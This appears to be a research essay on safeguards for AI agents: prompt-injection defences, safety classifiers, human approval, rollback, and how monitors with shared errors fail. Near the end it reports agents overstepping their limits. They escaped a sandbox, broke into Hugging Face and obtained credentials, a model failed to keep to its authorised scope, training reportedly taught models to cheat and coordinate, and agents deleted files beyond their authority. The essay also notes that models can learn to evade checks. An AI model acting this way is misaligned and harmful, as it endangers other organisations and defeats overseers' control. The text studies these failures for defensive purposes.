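| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. The small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run (68% of the time for the worst model), and repeated repairs used up tokens. A low attack rate means little without the number of tasks completed, because an agent that does nothing is also very hard to hijack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that even with GPT-4o, a stronger model, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

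CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, requires the model to commit to a list of changes before it reads any outside data. It permits a change only if the user's request states what the change will affect, such as the recipient of a payment. If the request doesn't say, CapLite asks the user. The employee on the shared server asked for more space without naming a directory, so CapLite would have to ask about every deletion. In the experiment nobody answered such questions, and the researchers counted those tasks as failures.

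### Classifiers

A classifier scores each command or message and blocks those that score above a threshold. It learns from examples of harmful and harmless behaviour, and it needs enough context to distinguish them. A classifier that reads only the command to delete "old_runs" has to give it the same score whether the directory is abandoned or essential. It could do better if it also received the owner's name, the list of open files and the date of last use, although none of these would reveal the audit.

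Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, the constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

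*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version that uses less computing. The earlier system examined requests and answers separately, so it missed some attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. Examining them together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but that change required 50% more computing.

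The researchers then reduced the computing needed by first screening conversations with a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to activations that the protected model has to compute anyway. The probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier that takes more computing, and the system combined the two scores to make its decision. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. It needed 3.5% as much computing as the researchers' version of the earlier design.

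Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system and found one serious hole. Cunningham and colleagues count a hole as serious if it yields answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This result measures how hard serious holes are to find, not the share of harmful requests that get through. The 0.05% figure may overstate the rate of wrongly blocked work, because some of the flagged queries may have been rightly blocked.

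A classifier for harmful deletions would probably do worse than one for weapons. Hardly any ordinary conversations concern weapons, so a classifier can rule out most traffic by subject alone. Safe and harmful deletions have the same subject and often the same wording, and differ only in facts about the files. Cunningham's results show that screening every output can take little compute, but not how accurately a classifier could judge an agent's commands.

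### Asking a person

A person can discover the audit by asking the colleague, while the other safeguards can use only the information they already have. But the person approving the deletion has to know whom to ask and have time to do it. If the agent reports that nobody has opened the files for eight months, a busy administrator may confirm the date and approve the deletion. The agent's explanation may also leave out what led it to choose that directory, as models' explanations often do.

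An administrator who has to approve every command will have little time to review each one, so the agent needs a way to choose which decisions to send for approval. Models tend to be overconfident about their own work, which makes them poor judges of when to ask. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether models would choose better if they knew their own weaknesses.

Wang first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight areas, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations. A model's weak areas were those where it scored below its own median. Wang then gave the models two-part tasks in which each part needed a different skill. For each part, a model could answer, use a tool or leave it for someone else to resolve. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak areas that a model went ahead with and got wrong.

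| What Wang changed | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.600 |
| Showed the model its own scores | 0.605 |
| Also told it to act on them | 0.514 |
| Had outside software enforce limits based on the scores | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference. Telling them to use the scores helped somewhat, but taking the decision away from them helped far more.

However, the measure exaggerates the improvement because a part that the model hands over never counts as a failure. Software that handed over every part would score zero, the best possible result. Wang also reports results across all parts for 11 of the models. With the outside limits, the share of parts that models handled themselves fell from 89.8% to 45.7%, and the share of all parts that they answered correctly without help fell from 32.4% to 21.0%.

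Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from models answering fewer parts. Without the limits, models answered $89.8 - 32.4 = 57.4\%$ of all parts wrongly. With the limits, they answered $45.7 - 21.0 = 24.7\%$ wrongly, a drop of 32.7 points. If the software had chosen which parts to hand over at random, the models' accuracy on the rest would have stayed at about 36%, and they would have answered 29.2% of all parts wrongly. Random selection would therefore have achieved 28.2 points of the drop, and selecting by weak area contributed the other 4.5.

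The value of handing work over also depends on who receives it. If every part handed over gets a correct answer, overall success rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. But in a sample of 540 such parts, people answered correctly 49.1% of the time and tools 52.0%. With help of that quality, overall success rose by only 10.2 percentage points. About 38.7% of the handovers were unnecessary, because the model would have answered correctly itself.

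The tasks were artificial, and about 28% of the results were missing because calls to the models failed. When Wang counted missing results as wrong answers, the confident failure rate fell from 0.71 to 0.35, a smaller improvement but still a large one. The experiment supports outside limits on work that a model is known to do badly, but it is weaker evidence that such limits can identify the particular tasks the model will fail.

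### Keeping a record and undoing mistakes

People can use a log of commands to see what happened and when, but the log doesn't prevent any harm. To reverse a deletion, they also need the deleted data. The agent could move the old results to another volume and erase them after a month. This would free the space immediately but take up 150 gigabytes on the other volume. Nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance, so reversal can correct errors that every other check has missed. Reversal fails if the colleague doesn't look for her files until the month is over.

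A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall a confidential email or undo a decision that someone made because the file was missing. The backup must also be out of the agent's reach, or one bad command could delete both the file and its backup, as happened to a company that lost its production database and the backup on the same volume.

When reversal does work, it changes which risks are worth taking. If success gains 1 and failure loses $L$, an agent should act only when its chance of success is above

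$$\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a loss of 3, the threshold is the 75% calculated earlier. If restoring the files reduces the loss to 0.5, the threshold falls to $0.5/1.5$, or about 33%. A good way to undo mistakes therefore lets the agent do more work, unlike permissions and classifiers, which reduce the amount it does.

### Ten harmful actions in 100,000

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a check catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the ten. It also flags

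$$0.01 \times 99{,}990 \approx 1{,}000$$

harmless actions, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. At two minutes each, a person would need about 34 hours to review them all, and might well have stopped reading carefully by the time a real one appeared.

With a second check that has the same error rates, the software can block an action if either check flags it, which catches more harm, or only if both do, which causes fewer false alarms. If the checks make independent errors, both miss a harmful action $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time. Blocking when either check flags an action would then catch 9.9 of the ten harmful actions on average and raise about 1,990 false alarms, while requiring both flags would catch 8.1 and raise about 10.

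In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes. Let $m$ be the chance that both miss a harmful action and $f$ the chance that both wrongly flag a harmless one. The rates are then

| Rule | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | $1 - m$ | $0.02 - f$ |
| Both flag | $0.8 + m$ | $f$ |

Suppose that when one check makes a mistake, the other makes the same mistake half the time, so $m = 0.05$ and $f = 0.005$.

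| Errors | Either flags: caught | Either flags: false alarms | Both flag: caught | Both flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.9 | 1,990 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Half shared | 9.5 | 1,500 | 8.5 | 500 |
| All shared | 9 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 |

Shared errors most weaken the main advantage of each rule. When the two checks share half their errors, requiring both flags leaves 500 false alarms instead of 10, and blocking on either flag misses five times as many harmful actions. If they share all their errors, the second check adds nothing.

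Developers should combine checks that use different information. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe, which uses the protected model's activations, and external classifiers, which use only the text of the conversation. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe needed almost no compute to run.

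On the server, a program that looks up which scheduled jobs use a directory would complement a language model that reads the command better than a second language model would, because two language models would probably share more errors. Neither kind of check would catch the audit, however many the administrator installed, because the disk holds no record of it.

The calculation also assumes that each check's error rate stays the same. An attacker who can keep trying will look for actions the check misses, and training against a check can teach a model to produce them. In either case, an error rate measured on ordinary actions will be too low.

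### Was it the sandbox or the model?

A real safeguard failed in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Un punto de inflexión de la inteligencia artificial*, a newspaper column in Prensa Libre, reports that OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet, and that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. The agents obtained internal data and credentials, but there was no evidence that they had altered Hugging Face's public models and datasets.

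LeCun blames such incidents on poor engineering and considers them entirely preventable. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". OpenAI's later incident, in which a model got onto the internet through a misconfigured name-lookup service, fits his account.

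The developers say the models were also at fault, because they did not stay within the scope of their tasks. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. A leaky sandbox would be a reason to repair the sandbox, but it would not by itself explain why OpenAI held back the model. However, outsiders have only a brief press account of those tests.

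Whether the agents did what people asked depends partly on whether rewarding a behavior in training counts as asking for it. According to Prensa Libre, OpenAI's technical report concluded that training had unintentionally taught the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. If that second-hand summary is right, the agents did what their training had rewarded, although nobody had told them to attack another company. LeCun would then be right that people caused the problem, but part of it would be in the models' weights, which a better sandbox can't correct.

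The experiments by Qu and colleagues, who are independent of the developers, support parts of both accounts. Spelling out the user's consent kept Claude Code within its authority, as LeCun's account would predict. But the agents that went too far already had access to the files they deleted, so they didn't need to escape from anything. A well-built sandbox might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would not protect the audit data from an agent with permission to delete it.

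To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same models in a repaired sandbox that also contains an imitation of another company's system. They would count all attempts to enter it, successful or not. In some runs the instructions would explicitly put that system off limits, and in others the agent would have to infer this. Only some of the tasks could be completed within the permitted scope. If the attempts stopped when the instructions were explicit, better instructions and sandboxes would solve most of the problem. If they continued, especially on tasks the agent could not otherwise finish, the developers would have to change the model as well. The imitation would have to be convincing, because a model that recognised it as a test might behave better than it would on a real network.
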